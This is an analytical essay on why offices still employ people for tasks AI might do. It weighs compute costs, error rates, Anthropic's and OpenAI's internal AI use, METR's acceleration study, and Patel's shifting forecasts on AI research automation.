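To illustrate with invented numbers, if the biologist spends two hours a week on the slides at $50 an hour, the task costs the lab about $5,000 a year. Collecting and labeling images, then training and testing a model, might cost $40,000, so the model would take eight years to pay for itself. The lab would have to start again whenever it changed how it prepared slides. A new technician could learn the job in a day or two.

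Both people at the dinner were right. The task was technically feasible, and automating it would have been a waste of money. Patel sees the models' inability to learn from a few examples and a little advice as their great weakness, and here that weakness would have cost the lab money. So "too expensive" and "not able enough" are harder to separate as reasons for not automating office work than they are for elevators.

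Sometimes the obstacle is only that nobody has built the product. Replying to Patel's June essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a model trained a little further on Patel's own material could handle his podcast tasks, but that no company offered an easy way to do this. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also predicted large gains in usefulness from fairly simple improvements to scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and organizes its work. Narayanan and Kapoor would class both as innovation.

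*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months, a 750-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year.

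Consider what the 13-fold rate does to a task that is uneconomic today. An insurance clerk on $40 an hour takes 12 minutes to check a claim against the policy, which costs $8. Suppose an AI agent can match the clerk's accuracy only by running an expensive model for a long time, at $20 a claim. No sensible insurer would switch. After t years the agent costs 20 ÷ 13ᵗ dollars, and it matches the clerk when

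20 ÷ 13ᵗ = 8, so t = ln(2.5) ÷ ln(13) ≈ 0.36 years

or a little over four months. After a year it costs $1.54. If a person still spends three minutes looking over each claim, at $2, the agent has to get below $6, which takes between five and six months.

Cheaper computing does not fix mistakes, though. If the agent wrongly pays 2 more claims in every 100 than the clerk does, and each mistake costs $500, the extra errors cost an average of $10 a claim. The insurer would then lose money even if the agent were free. Epoch AI's figure also leaves out the cost of connecting the agent to the insurer's records.

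An office may still employ a clerk because computing is too expensive or because language models make too many errors. In the first case, the clerk's presence is almost no evidence about whether the job will be automated next year. In the second, it is decent evidence of a technical limit.

### Inside the AI laboratories

If a language model could do an office job, someone at a company that builds AI would notice, because these companies face the fewest of the usual barriers to using it. Their staff know the models best, their managers want to use them, and they get new models before customers do. Competitors also push them to move quickly.

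Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work. Patel (2026) reported in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the tenth of OpenAI researchers who used AI most each went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. At $7,000 a day, that would come to $1.75 million each over 250 working days. In 2025 Patel had expected companies to spend on this scale once AI could do human work. In one small part of the economy they now do, though OpenAI pays only cost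 price for its own models.

Anthropic's progress has not kept pace with the 45-fold increase in its code output. METR examined the company for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, using internal performance data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests were analyzed, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

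The difference between 45 and 2 has a simple explanation. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by

1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

If writing code was half of Anthropic's work and became 45 times faster, its work overall would go 1.96 times as fast. If writing is a fifth of the work in an ordinary office, the same improvement makes the office 1.24 times as fast. Accountants and managers spend much of their day in meetings, on phone calls and waiting for other people, so large gains on some tasks can coexist with McKinsey's flat profits.

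There are good reasons not to assume that every office will follow Anthropic. Code is easier to check than most office work. Code and its history are also already in files that a model can read, while much of what an office manager knows was never written down. Anthropic also sells the product it is praising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only some of the evidence. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other AI developers.

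Tests on open-ended work support the caution. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a wide and growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their project CRUX, frontier AI agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers on it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Research is not typical office work, but as with most office work, only a knowledgeable person can judge the quality of the result, which is often not true of programming.

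### Patel's change of view

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as naturally as a person. By November 2026 he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, though earlier that year he would have said this was most of a decade away.

Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind, and office adoption had little to do with it. In about two years, AI had gone from failing at high school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem. Patel thinks AI research suits the models even better, because a laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it can measure both. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then to build systems with the abilities that today's systems lack.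 In December 2025 he had called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build general AI.

Cindy Wu objected that someone has to define a score well before anyone can improve it, and that defining it is most of the work. Patel discussed her objection in a follow-up and answered that good scores already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The CRUX result supports Wu's objection for now, since choosing what to measure is part of open-ended research.

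In the follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still called AI worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "it can't be my video editor". However, he no longer argued that because AI can't do something yet, it won't for a long time.

His judgment of the present looks about right if it refers to whole jobs. The table gives rough guesses at how likely people would be to still do each kind of work if the models could do it, and applies Bayes' rule from a starting probability of 50 percent. The row for whole jobs assumes that an AI able to do them would have been on sale for a year.

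| Work that people still do | Chance of this if models could do it | Likelihood ratio | Probability that models can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole office job in an ordinary company | 10% | 10 | 91% |
| One routine task in an ordinary company | 80% | 1.25 | 56% |
| One routine task in an AI laboratory | 10% | 10 | 91% |

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the figure for whole jobs much higher than 10 percent. But even on their view, if software could do everything an office worker does, some company should have adopted it quickly, and new companies with no staff to retrain could have used it from the start.

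All three probabilities describe the models on sale today. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led under 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 percent by August. Someone who concluded in February that Claude could not lead such work would have been right at the time, but that conclusion was out of date by August.
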